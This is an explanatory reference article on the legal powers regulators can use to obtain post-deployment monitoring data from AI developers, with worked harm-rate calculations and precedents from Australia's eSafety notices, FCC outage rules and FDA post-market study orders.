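# Legal Power to Compel Post-Deployment Monitoring Data from AI Developers

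## What is post-deployment monitoring data, and what kinds of legal power can produce it?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves, and the effects of its use, after an organisation has put it into operation. Companies do some of this for their own purposes, and regulators increasingly want the results. Sometimes a company has the data but will not share it, and sometimes nobody has collected it, in which case a demand for documents will not help.

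Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has come close to asking companies how often their chatbots contribute to self-harm. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, which offer AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or romantic partner). According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chub AI did not check its users' prompts for self-harm. When eSafety asked for the error rates of the companies' detection tools, Chub AI had none, and Nomi replied that it had once had figures for some of its tools but no longer recorded them.

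Three of the companies could at least count the user reports about self-harm that they had confirmed as breaches of their own rules between July and September 2025. Character.AI had 642, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. These counts don't measure injuries, because they cover only breaches of the rules that somebody reported. They also come with no figure for how much people used each service, so Nomi's lower count may mean that it is safer than Character.AI or just that it is much smaller. eSafety's survey suggests that size explains at least part of the difference, since 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used Character.AI and 0.3% had used Nomi. But the survey covers only Australian children and the report counts cover the whole world, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful rate.

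Public sources do no better. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked almost the same question about US users: in how many conversations with people seeking support over self-harm does a chatbot encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it? They searched a public database of AI incidents drawn largely from news reports. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Some of the twelve entries describe one person, while another is based on an OpenAI statement about its users in general.

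A large developer that is willing to measure can produce more informative figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because this is a share of users, it can be compared across products of different sizes, unlike the Australian counts. But it still measures only what people typed. OpenAI gave no count of what happened to them afterwards, and it warned that the estimate could change materially as its methods changed. OpenAI also chose what to measure and when to publish.

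### Terms

Telemetry is data that a product records automatically during use and sends to its maker, or that a hosted service logs on its own servers. Chatbot telemetry is mostly server logs of prompts, replies, times, and safety-filter flags. An incident report is an account of one harmful or potentially harmful event, sent to a regulator. The 642 reports at Character.AI were user complaints to the company, so they are not incident reports in this sense, though some might have led to one.

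Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It is measured as an amount of use, in units that depend on the product and the harm, such as miles driven, patients treated, users, or conversations. Exposure is the denominator of a harm rate. Without it, a high count of harms could mean that a product is dangerous or only that it is widely used.

A developer is the company that trains or supplies an AI model. A deployer is the organisation that uses a model or product with its own customers, staff or the public. One company can be both. Character.AI, for example, offered its service directly to the public, and about a third of the models behind it were its own. Chub AI built its service entirely on models that outside communities had adapted and shared, some of which it adapted further. A law that put duties only on the original developers of those models might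 not cover Chub AI, even though it ran the service people used.

### Three kinds of data, and who holds them

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the data into three kinds by where in the supply chain they arise.

Model integration and use covers which applications run on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily. The host, the company whose servers run the model, usually has this information. Application use covers what people do with a particular product, such as therapy or screening job applicants, and whether the system can browse the web or use other tools. The company that provides the application usually has this information. Incidents and impacts are the harms, near misses and wider effects on society. Companies learn of some of these, but much of the evidence lies with the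 people affected, and researchers have to find it through incident reports, surveys and economic statistics. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that an affected person need not be a user. A job applicant screened out by a recruiter's AI system may never learn that the recruiter used one.

OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it holds the first two kinds of data itself. In other arrangements, the data is split between companies. Microsoft has hosted a model for the French developer Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and checked what users typed but not what the model replied. Contracts divide the data further, because application providers generally expect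 their host to keep usage confidential.

Monitoring data is hardest to collect for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many of these models still run on rented cloud servers, where a host processes usage data. But people can also run them on private hardware, in which case the developer may see no usage data. Stein and colleagues note that collecting data at scale from so many small hosts is difficult.

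The word "interconnected" in their title refers to their main argument, that governments should link these kinds of data because each is weak alone. For the self-harm question, application data could identify the conversations in which a user was at risk, but only impact data could establish what the user then did. A regulator would need both kinds of data for the same people before it could draw any conclusion about the chatbot's contribution.

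Developers need reports from people outside the company because automated monitoring misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were production failures at a cloud provider, which are presumably easier to detect automatically than an injury in somebody's home. The paper adds that some harms with diffuse effects may be invisible to both developers and deployers, so detection depends entirely on reports from the people harmed.

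### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical obstacles to monitoring AI systems after deployment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with specialists from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

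They found that each company sees only its own part of the chain. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports what it learns. Participants also complained that they could not inspect how outside applications handled data. Employers often do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts.

Information sharing was described as "immature". Participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and according to the literature there was no central body to receive such reports. Some obstacles are legal. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also prevent disclosure. Participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and regard much of the relevant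 information as proprietary.

For anyone drafting a law, the most important finding is that there are no trusted standards for monitoring a deployed AI system. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Suitable measures vary by use, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. If a regulator now ordered every chatbot company to report a self-harm rate, it would probably get figures it could not compare, because each company would have to invent its own definition. Rao and colleagues also list telemetry among the underused sources, so some companies may hold useful data they have never analysed.

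This is a record of what practitioners said, taken from anonymous notes. It shows that people in the field run into these problems, but not how often. Its scope is also too narrow for the self-harm question, because it covers only measurements of the AI system and the components around it, not broader social and economic indicators. Other evidence supports what it says about visibility. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, found that usage and impact after deployment are among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that developers increasingly share information in private, and that recent legislation also tends to favor private sharing. A regulator may therefore come to see more than the public does, if it has the authority to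 ask.

### Five legal powers

That authority comes in several forms, listed below roughly in order of reach. The classification is this reference's own, and actual statutes combine these powers and use other names for them.

- A records power is authority to obtain information that a company already holds. With it, an agency could demand the results of safety tests that are sitting in a chatbot company's files.
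- A reporting power is authority to require reports of specified future events or figures. As eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains, section 49(2) of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets the regulator make online services report at regular intervals on how they meet the government's safety expectations, with civil penalties behind the demand.
- A retention power is authority to require that a company make records or keep them for a set time. Under the EU's AI Act, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control.
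- A study power is authority to order a company to collect new data to answer a stated question. The US medical-device regulator can order a manufacturer to study certain devices that are already on sale.
- A design power is authority to require that a company build a product to record or transmit data. Aviation regulators use one when they require airliners to carry flight recorders.

Each of these powers requires something different from a company. Running a study can cost far more than handing over a file, and a duty to build recording into a product affects every user. Legislatures therefore have reason to grant the powers separately and to attach different limits to each. An agency has only the authority that its legislature has granted, so a company has good reason to contest an order that exceeds it.

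The Australian notices show that a regulator asking for existing records can't get data that a company never recorded or didn't keep. Legally, the notices required a report, but eSafety issued them on 16 October about a period that had ended on 30 September. It was in effect using a power to obtain records, because companies could no longer start recording anything for that period. Nomi said it no longer kept the error rates. eSafety's power to require periodic reports covers future periods, so it could in principle get a different answer next time.

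Even a forward-looking duty may produce little data if the company keeps no records. Many reporting duties have a notice trigger, meaning they begin only when the company learns of an event. A company that, like Chub AI, does not check prompts for self-harm would rarely learn of one. Careful drafting can solve part of this problem. If a company must file a monthly count of flagged conversations, whether or not it has counted them before, it has to start flagging and counting. But the filing still contains only a total, and without the underlying conversations nobody can recount it or use the same data to answer a new question. eSafety did no technical testing to verify what the four companies told it.

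An order to keep logs would preserve the conversations, but it would not oblige the company to read them. Nor would it oblige anyone to do the new research needed to find out whether users came to harm. Logs do not record what happens to users after a chat ends, so researchers would have to follow up people who had agreed to take part, or link their conversations to health records. They would also need a comparison group. People already at risk of self-harm may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a high rate of self-harm among users would not by itself show that the chatbot had contributed.

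A study power applies to the product as it already exists, so a developer whose open-weight model runs on other people's computers may have no way to find the users it is supposed to study. A design power could require a recording function before release, although someone who controls the software could probably remove it. A design power has the longest reach, but it does not include the other powers. A legislature can require a recorder in every product without giving any agency the right to read what it records. The regulator would then still need a records power to see the data.

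## How are counts of harm turned into rates per unit of use?

A regulator that has obtained a count of harms still has to relate it to how much people used the product. The calculation is a division, with both figures covering the same period:

harm rate = number of harms ÷ exposure

Suppose two chatbot services each report a year of incidents. Service A has 300 incidents in 10 billion conversations, or 0.03 per million. Service B has 60 in 500 million, or 0.12 per million. B's rate is four times A's, even though B had a fifth as many incidents, so an agency that saw only the incident counts would probably investigate the wrong service first. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates. If incidents occur independently, the 95% ranges are about 0.09 to 0.15 per million for B and 0.027 to 0.033 for A.

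A third service, C, has had 10 million conversations and no incidents. Its measured rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If each conversation has a small probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. For C the bound is 0.3 per million, two and a half times B's measured rate. C would need 100 million conversations without an incident to show with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than A's.

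These calculations assume that the services detect all their incidents. Suppose A detects 80% of them and B only 20%. Dividing each count by the share detected gives 375 real incidents at A and 300 at B, so the rates become 0.0375 and 0.6 per million, a sixteenfold gap. If the detection shares were swapped, both services would have a rate of 0.15 per million. A reported rate therefore depends partly on how hard the company looks for incidents, so a company can lower its reported rate by looking less.

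The number of reviewers a company employs can change its count of harms. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content. If a company in that position hired more reviewers, it would probably confirm more incidents even if its users were no worse off.

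Public databases miss far more. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in such a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, someone must recognise the AI system's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Because the losses multiply, fewer than 2% of incidents would reach the database if half got through each filter. Real losses are also uneven. A sudden death covered in English-language news is much more likely to be recorded than the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes without public notice.

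### What to divide by

Conversations are only one measure of use. Suppose A has 100 million users and B has 25 million, and the average conversation is 1,000 tokens long on A and 10,000 on B. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes and generates. The incidents are the same as before.

| Denominator | Service A | Service B | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.03 per million | 0.12 per million | B, by 4 times |
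| Users | 3 per million | 2.4 per million | A, by 1.25 times |
| Tokens | 30 per trillion | 12 per trillion | A, by 2.5 times |

B looks worse per conversation and better on the other two measures because its users open fewer conversations and stay in each one much longer, so each company could truthfully advertise a figure that favors it.

For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the obvious units of use are hours of operation and tasks completed. These can also rank agents differently. Suppose one agent completes 1,000 tasks in 500 hours with five incidents, and a faster one completes 1,000 tasks in 100 hours with two. The faster agent has fewer incidents per 1,000 tasks (two against five) but more per 100 hours (two against one). A customer with a fixed amount of work should prefer the rate per task. Hours make more sense for risks that accumulate while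 an agent is left running, such as when it has standing access to a company's network.

Some of these units are easy to manipulate. A company that logs every edited file as a task will report a lower rate than one that logs the whole project as a single task. Tokens are simple to count, but a model that writes more reasoning before it answers will have a lower rate per token even if it causes just as much harm. The number of users is harder to inflate, though one person may have several accounts and a family may share one.

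The right unit depends on the decision. A parent choosing an app for a child wants the risk per user over a year or so. An engineer comparing two versions of a model wants the rate per conversation or per reply, since the new version may also change how much people use it.

### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI gave figures for both users and messages. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some people may be in both groups.

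OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and how the model should respond to them. It reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, then estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic matched them. It estimated that 0.05% of messages matched the definition for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% matched the one for psychosis or mania.

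The choice of denominator matters even within this one set of figures. Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and suicidal planning are equally common when OpenAI counts users (0.15% each), but attachment is less common when it counts messages (0.03% against 0.05%). Some of that difference comes from the definitions, because the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

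A weekly share is also different from an annual one. If the same people showed signs every week, 0.15% of a fixed group of users would be affected over a year. If different people did so each week, the figure would be 7.8%. The post doesn't report where the annual figure falls between these extremes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often as time goes on, which complicates comparisons over time. Someone who has more conversations in a week has more chances to be counted, so the share of users showing signs could rise even if the share of messages showing them stayed the same.

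Newer information mostly concerns the number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. At the October 2025 rate, that would mean about 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning. Later in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues still relied on that rate. They noted that, as of May, no equivalent figure existed for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

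OpenAI's 2025 rates also combine users of all ages, although most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers. The average could be low even if the rate among teenagers is much higher. OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times story *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

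When software does the counting, it makes errors in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The share of users it flags, the apparent rate, is made up of true cases caught and non-cases flagged by mistake:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

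true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the apparent rate is 0.15% and the classifier has a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 80%, the numerator is 0.0015 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0005 and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.799, so the true rate is about 0.06%. In a million users, the classifier flags 1,500, of whom about 500 are true cases and 1,000 are mistakes. It misses another 125 true cases. The classifier wrongly flags only about 0.1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that these mistakes make up two thirds of the flags.

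The result depends heavily on specificity. At 99.95% specificity, the estimated true rate would be about 0.125%, twice as high. At 99.85%, it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 80% to 50%, with specificity back at 99.9%, would raise the estimate only to 0.1%.

The two error rates in this example are invented. OpenAI published neither rate for its own system and did not say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for false alarms. It did compare its task to testing for a rare disease, and said it had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The true figure could therefore be well below 0.15%, or above it if the system misses many cases and raises few false alarms.

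To correct such a figure, a regulator would need the company to measure both error rates by having people check a random sample of conversations under suitable privacy protections. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to examine 3,000 non-cases without finding a false alarm to show that specificity is at least 99.9%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among everyone the classifier did not flag. In the example above, reviewers would have to check about 8,000 unflagged users to find one missed case.

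### Which harms count, and what caused them

A count can also mislead by treating very different events as equal. Of the twelve entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their self-harm question for 2025, six described an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which testers got a chatbot to respond badly, and the other three were general accounts of a pattern. A second database, run by the OECD, gave 77 matches for the same year. After the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, three cases remained, in which four people were harmed.

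Severity classes deal with part of this. They group harms of similar gravity, such as deaths, injuries that need treatment, and distress, and give each group its own rate. Each rate is then based on fewer incidents, which makes it less certain. If two of service B's 60 incidents were deaths, the 95% range for its death rate would run from about 0.0005 to 0.014 per million conversations, nearly a thirtyfold spread. Many services would have no deaths to report, so only the 3/n bound would be available. Companies also have to use the same classes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that the field has no standard system for classifying AI incidents. The field also hasn't settled whether a fault that harms many people, or that keeps recurring, is one incident or many.

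Even a precise rate of serious harm among users does not show whether the product caused the harm. The simplest way to estimate how much it caused is to subtract the rate among similar people who do not use the product. If 12 in 100,000 users injured themselves in a year, and 10 in 100,000 comparable non-users did, the estimate would be that the product caused 2 injuries per 100,000 users and that the other 10 would have happened anyway.

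The accuracy of this subtraction depends on how similar the comparison group is to the users, and people who turn to a chatbot in distress probably differ from those who don't. The subtraction also shows only the net effect. If a chatbot talks some users out of hurting themselves and encourages others to do it, the net effect could be zero even though some users are being harmed. A regulator might care mainly about the net effect when deciding whether to ban a product, but needs to know about the harmful replies when deciding whether to order a fix.

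### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for cases where nobody has published a full count of either harm or use. It estimates harm and use separately for two consecutive periods and compares how fast each has changed. The analyst starts by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period. In the self-harm question, the exposure is only conversations in which US users seek support. This is a much better denominator than all conversations, which would make a service look safe if many people used it for unrelated tasks such as homework.

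The analyst then grades the evidence. Direct measurement by an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then experts' guesses. If experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst gives no estimate. Where use is growing, the framework labels a problem "escalating" if harm per unit of use is rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. Where use is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". Trends too uncertain to judge are "unclassifiable".

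For self-harm, the paper estimated that the chatbot had about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and responded badly in about 2.4 million of them. In 2025, it had about 12 million and responded badly in about 4 million. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The paper's verdict was "mitigating", which had a weight of 58.6% in its simulation, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

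These results contain less independent evidence than they appear to. The researchers had no count of the conversations, so they applied OpenAI's 0.15% to the estimated number of US users of all the main chatbots in both years, then multiplied by the share of undesired responses, which they also derived from OpenAI's post. The growth in exposure therefore reflects only growth in users. The fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's account of improvements in its own models, which the researchers also applied to its competitors. The 60% is probably too high as well, because it is based on figures for "challenging" conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

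The method still works well when errors stay constant. If the true share of at-risk users had been 0.06% in both years, the estimates of harm and exposure would shrink by the same proportion and the conclusion would not change, although the 4 million bad responses in 2025 would become about 1.6 million. A regulator that only wants to know whether things are getting better can therefore use an imperfect classifier, as long as the company does not change it between measurements, but OpenAI, for example, expects to keep changing its tools.

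The paper's incident counts are much more reliable for autonomous vehicles, because US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. The crash reports don't include mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from an industry association's figures and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US source of driverless miles. Their estimates of 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025 imply that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

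The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which was 49% on one measure and 68% on another. The paper used the average. Using either share alone would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5. The rate fell in both cases, so the "mitigating" verdict looks sound, but a figure this uncertain would be a poor basis for a safety limit.

The framework produced no conclusion about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms or about deepfake scams. The exposure is unknown because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

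### A unit of use fixed by law

Companies that choose their own denominators may choose different ones, and each has an incentive to pick the most flattering. A rule can prevent this by specifying the unit. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, did so for service outages. Its *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) measures outages in user-minutes, the length of an outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it could affect. Companies must generally report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and totals at least 900,000 user-minutes, as a 30-minute outage that could affect 30,000 users does.

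The FCC rejected several alternatives, for reasons that also apply to AI. Its older rules had counted "customers", a term it considered more ambiguous than "users" and one that undercounted the people affected when a large organisation lost service. Counting customers would cause the same problem for an AI developer that sells access to a business with thousands of staff. Some companies wanted to count blocked calls, but the FCC concluded that this would miss many of the users affected. It also rejected voluntary reporting because it found no persuasive evidence that a voluntary scheme would work.

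The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, also prescribe the calculation. When a switch fails, a wireless company must multiply the number of large cell sites disabled by its average number of users per site. The FCC adopted a common method in 2016 for wireless companies, whatever technology they used. The average will be wrong for most individual sites, but the companies' figures are comparable because they all use the same method. For ordinary telephony, the rules base user-minutes on telephone numbers, which companies can count without knowing how many people share a line. An AI rule could similarly specify whether companies count accounts or people.

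User-minutes in these rules measure lost service and determine which outages a company must report. To turn them into a rate, somebody would have to divide the minutes lost by all the minutes of service due in the same period, which for a company with 10 million users comes to about 5.3 trillion a year. Wireless companies already need their total number of users to work out the average per cell site, so they should be able to supply the total minutes due with little extra work. Outsiders could not easily calculate the rate, because the FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) explains.

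The rules also cover cases where a company lacks the data. At certain switching facilities, where outages are still measured by blocked calls, the company must use live counts if it can. Otherwise it must estimate from call volumes at the same time of day and week within the previous 90 days, or failing that, from volumes recorded after the outage began. If none of these is available, it must report the outage anyway. An AI rule could adopt the same default, requiring a developer that can't determine how many users encountered a fault to report it as though the number were over the threshold.

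## What can the US medical-device regulator order a manufacturer to study after sale?

The FCC's formula works because telephone companies can count or estimate their users. Where nobody has collected the figures, a regulator needs the power to order a study. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order a manufacturer to study a medical device that is already on sale. FDA has used such orders to measure how often hospital instruments stay contaminated after cleaning, but manufacturers have completed few of the studies it has ordered.

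### How an order works

US law divides devices into three risk classes, and section 522 covers the upper two. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives electrocardiographs and powered bone drills as examples of class II and implantable pacemakers as an example of class III, the highest-risk class. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360l. Postmarket surveillance*, which contains section 522, a class II or III device qualifies if it meets at least one of four conditions:

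- Its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.
- FDA expects significant use among children, which it takes to mean anyone under 22.
- Its maker intends it to stay in the body for more than a year.
- It sustains or supports life, and patients use it outside hospitals and similar facilities.

FDA staff first identify a surveillance question, which is the issue the study must resolve. The question may come from incident reports, a recall or the medical literature. Under the agency's guidance on these orders, *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), staff consider whether existing data or a simpler step, such as new labelling, would deal with the problem instead. If not, FDA sends the manufacturer an order that identifies the device and gives the reason for the study.

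The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a plan. The eCFR's *Part 822—Postmarket Surveillance* (2002) requires the plan to specify who or what the study will follow, the outcomes it will measure, the sample size, the data sources and the statistical tests. FDA has 60 days to decide whether the plan will produce useful data and whether the person in charge is qualified.

Surveillance must start within 15 months of the order. FDA normally treats the enrolment of the first patient as the start. It recommends enrolling 20% of patients by month 18, half by month 21 and all by month 24.

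FDA can require up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, in which researchers choose the subjects at the outset and collect data from then on. A longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or, failing that, a formal dispute process. For devices with significant use among children, FDA can order a longer study on its own authority if it needs the extra time to assess, for example, effects on growth and development.

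The 36 months begin when the study starts, so a manufacturer could begin in month 15, finish in month 51 and file its final report in month 54, and FDA could take two more months to review it, without anyone missing a deadline. Manufacturers normally submit interim reports every six months for the first two years and then annually, so FDA should see some of the data much earlier.

An order also requires the manufacturer to keep the study's data for two years after FDA accepts the final report, and it lets FDA inspectors copy the study's records, including any that contractors hold. These powers don't extend to the company's other files.

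A manufacturer that fails to comply with an order commits a prohibited act, and its device counts as "misbranded". FDA can then pursue seizure of the product, an injunction, civil fines or prosecution. If the manufacturer formally disputes the order, the law suspends these consequences during the review unless FDA considers action necessary to protect public health. A manufacturer that takes the device off the market must still carry on with its approved plan unless FDA releases it from that duty.

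### From a standing duty to individual orders

Congress created this power in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required surveillance of some devices and let FDA decide whether to require it for others. According to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a handbook from a professional body for regulatory specialists, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 replaced both provisions with a power to order surveillance, and also set the 36-month limit. Congress extended the power to devices used by children in 2007. In 2012 it added the 15-month deadline and made explicit that FDA can issue an order when it authorises a device or at any time afterwards.

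The 1997 change spared manufacturers from running unnecessary studies. But it also required FDA to identify a question before it could act, which can take a long time. Iwaishi and Iwasaki (2020), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Postmarket Surveillance Study Orders*, examined 338 orders in FDA's database. For devices that FDA had cleared through its ordinary process, the order came an average of 3,320 days (about nine years) after the first clearance. The longest gap was 36 years. A few large batches of orders for older products probably account for much of the average.

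### Why a study gives a rate

FDA usually learns about device problems through adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report an event within 30 days of being notified of it, or within five working days in certain high-risk cases. According to RAPS, manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, FDA's public database of device problems. RAPS also covered a study that found nearly a third of reports were late. Because manufacturers only have to report events they are notified of, the system misses problems that nobody brings to them. Even a complete set of reports would not show how often problems occur, because it would not include how much the devices were used.

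A study starts with a set of people or devices to follow, so researchers know the denominator before any harm occurs. Suppose a manufacturer enrols 1,000 patients who have a new implant and follows them for three years. If 30 implants fail, the failure rate is 3%. If 200 patients drop out and researchers find 30 failures among the other 800, the true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the missing implants failed, to 23%, if they all did. Dropouts can ruin a study, and FDA expects manufacturers to make every effort to prevent them. Researchers can't calculate even this range from adverse-event reports, because nobody knows how many patients are missing from them.

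The regulations list "the actual rate of anticipated adverse events" among the things a study can reveal. They also treat a known complication as unforeseen if it occurs more often than anticipated, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a result just because the label already mentions the risk.

Some study designs that FDA allows do not give a rate. A case-control study compares device use among patients who have had a complication with use among patients who have not. This can show whether the device is associated with the complication, but not how often users suffer it. In what FDA calls enhanced surveillance, the manufacturer analyses reports systematically but still waits for other people to send them. To be sure of getting a rate, FDA has to ask for one in the surveillance question and reject any plan that would not produce it.

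BMJ Group (2025) quotes an editorial that favours a third approach, active surveillance using data from routine health care. This would provide a denominator without a separate study for each device, if the health records identify both the device and the outcome.

### The duodenoscope orders

Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine. US doctors use them in more than 500,000 procedures a year. According to FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alerted the agency in 2013 to a possible link between the devices and drug-resistant bacteria. Patients were catching infections even where hospitals had followed the cleaning instructions. On 5 October 2015, FDA ordered the three US suppliers, Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax, to study, among other things, what percentage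 of used duodenoscopes remained contaminated after cleaning.

According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2018) to Fujifilm, the agency did not approve the company's sampling plan until December 2016, more than 14 months after the order. The plan called for 826 samples, the first 85 by February 2017, but by mid-January 2018 Fujifilm had collected and analysed only 17.

Seventeen samples are far too few to measure a rate of a few per cent. If 5.4% of duodenoscopes were contaminated, all 17 samples would still have a 39% chance of coming back clean. A clean result from all 826 would have been much more informative, since the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the contamination rate at about 0.36%.

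FDA sent warning letters to all three companies in March 2018 and told Fujifilm that its device was misbranded. Fujifilm kept selling the device and told Healio (2018), a medical news service, that FDA had not objected to continued marketing. FDA had good reason for restraint, because doctors use duodenoscopes to treat life-threatening conditions and seizing them would also have harmed patients. But a manufacturer that knows this has less reason to fear the penalty.

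The companies responded with plans to catch up, and FDA published interim results that December. ACP Gastroenterology's *New data show even higher rates of duodenoscope contamination* (2019) reported that, by April 2019, up to 5.4% of properly collected samples had tested positive for high-concern organisms. The studies' designers had assumed a contamination rate below 0.4%, according to an archived FDA notice.

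Incident reports alone could not have shown that as many as one duodenoscope sample in 19 still carried dangerous bacteria. They would have suggested that the problem was fading, because reports of infections linked to the devices peaked at 250 in 2015 and fell below 100 in 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duodenoscope contamination rates higher than expected, says FDA*. Infections may really have fallen, since contamination does not always cause infection and hospitals may have cleaned the devices more carefully.

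In August 2019, FDA advised hospitals to start switching to designs that are easier to clean or need no cleaning. By then the manufacturers were withdrawing the older models, and FDA ordered studies of replacements with disposable end caps. In 2022, Fujifilm's study of a newer model found high-concern organisms in 1.1% of samples, compared with 4% to 6% for similar older models. Because both figures were rates, FDA could tell hospitals that newer designs reduced the risk. But the first results had taken more than three years, and hospitals used the older models throughout that time.

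### Studies required as a condition of approval

FDA has a separate power to require a post-approval study when it first approves some devices for rare diseases or any device that goes through premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most devices instead take a quicker route called 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to GAO, FDA cleared more than 2,500 devices this way in 2014 and gave premarket approval to about 25.

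FDA can't require a post-approval study for a cleared device, so it has to use section 522. It can make a section 522 study a condition of clearance only if it expects the device to have significant use among children. Section 522 orders therefore mostly concern devices that already reached patients with less clinical evidence. Cleared devices accounted for about 94% of the ordered studies that GAO reviewed.

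GAO compared the progress of the two kinds of study as of February 2015:

| Status | Post-approval studies ordered since January 2007 | Section 522 studies ordered since May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 62 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Ongoing, on schedule | 182 (58%) | 21 (5%) |
| Ongoing, delayed | 43 (14%) | 19 (5%) |
| Inactive | 26 (8%) | 344 (88%) |
| Total | 313 | 392 |

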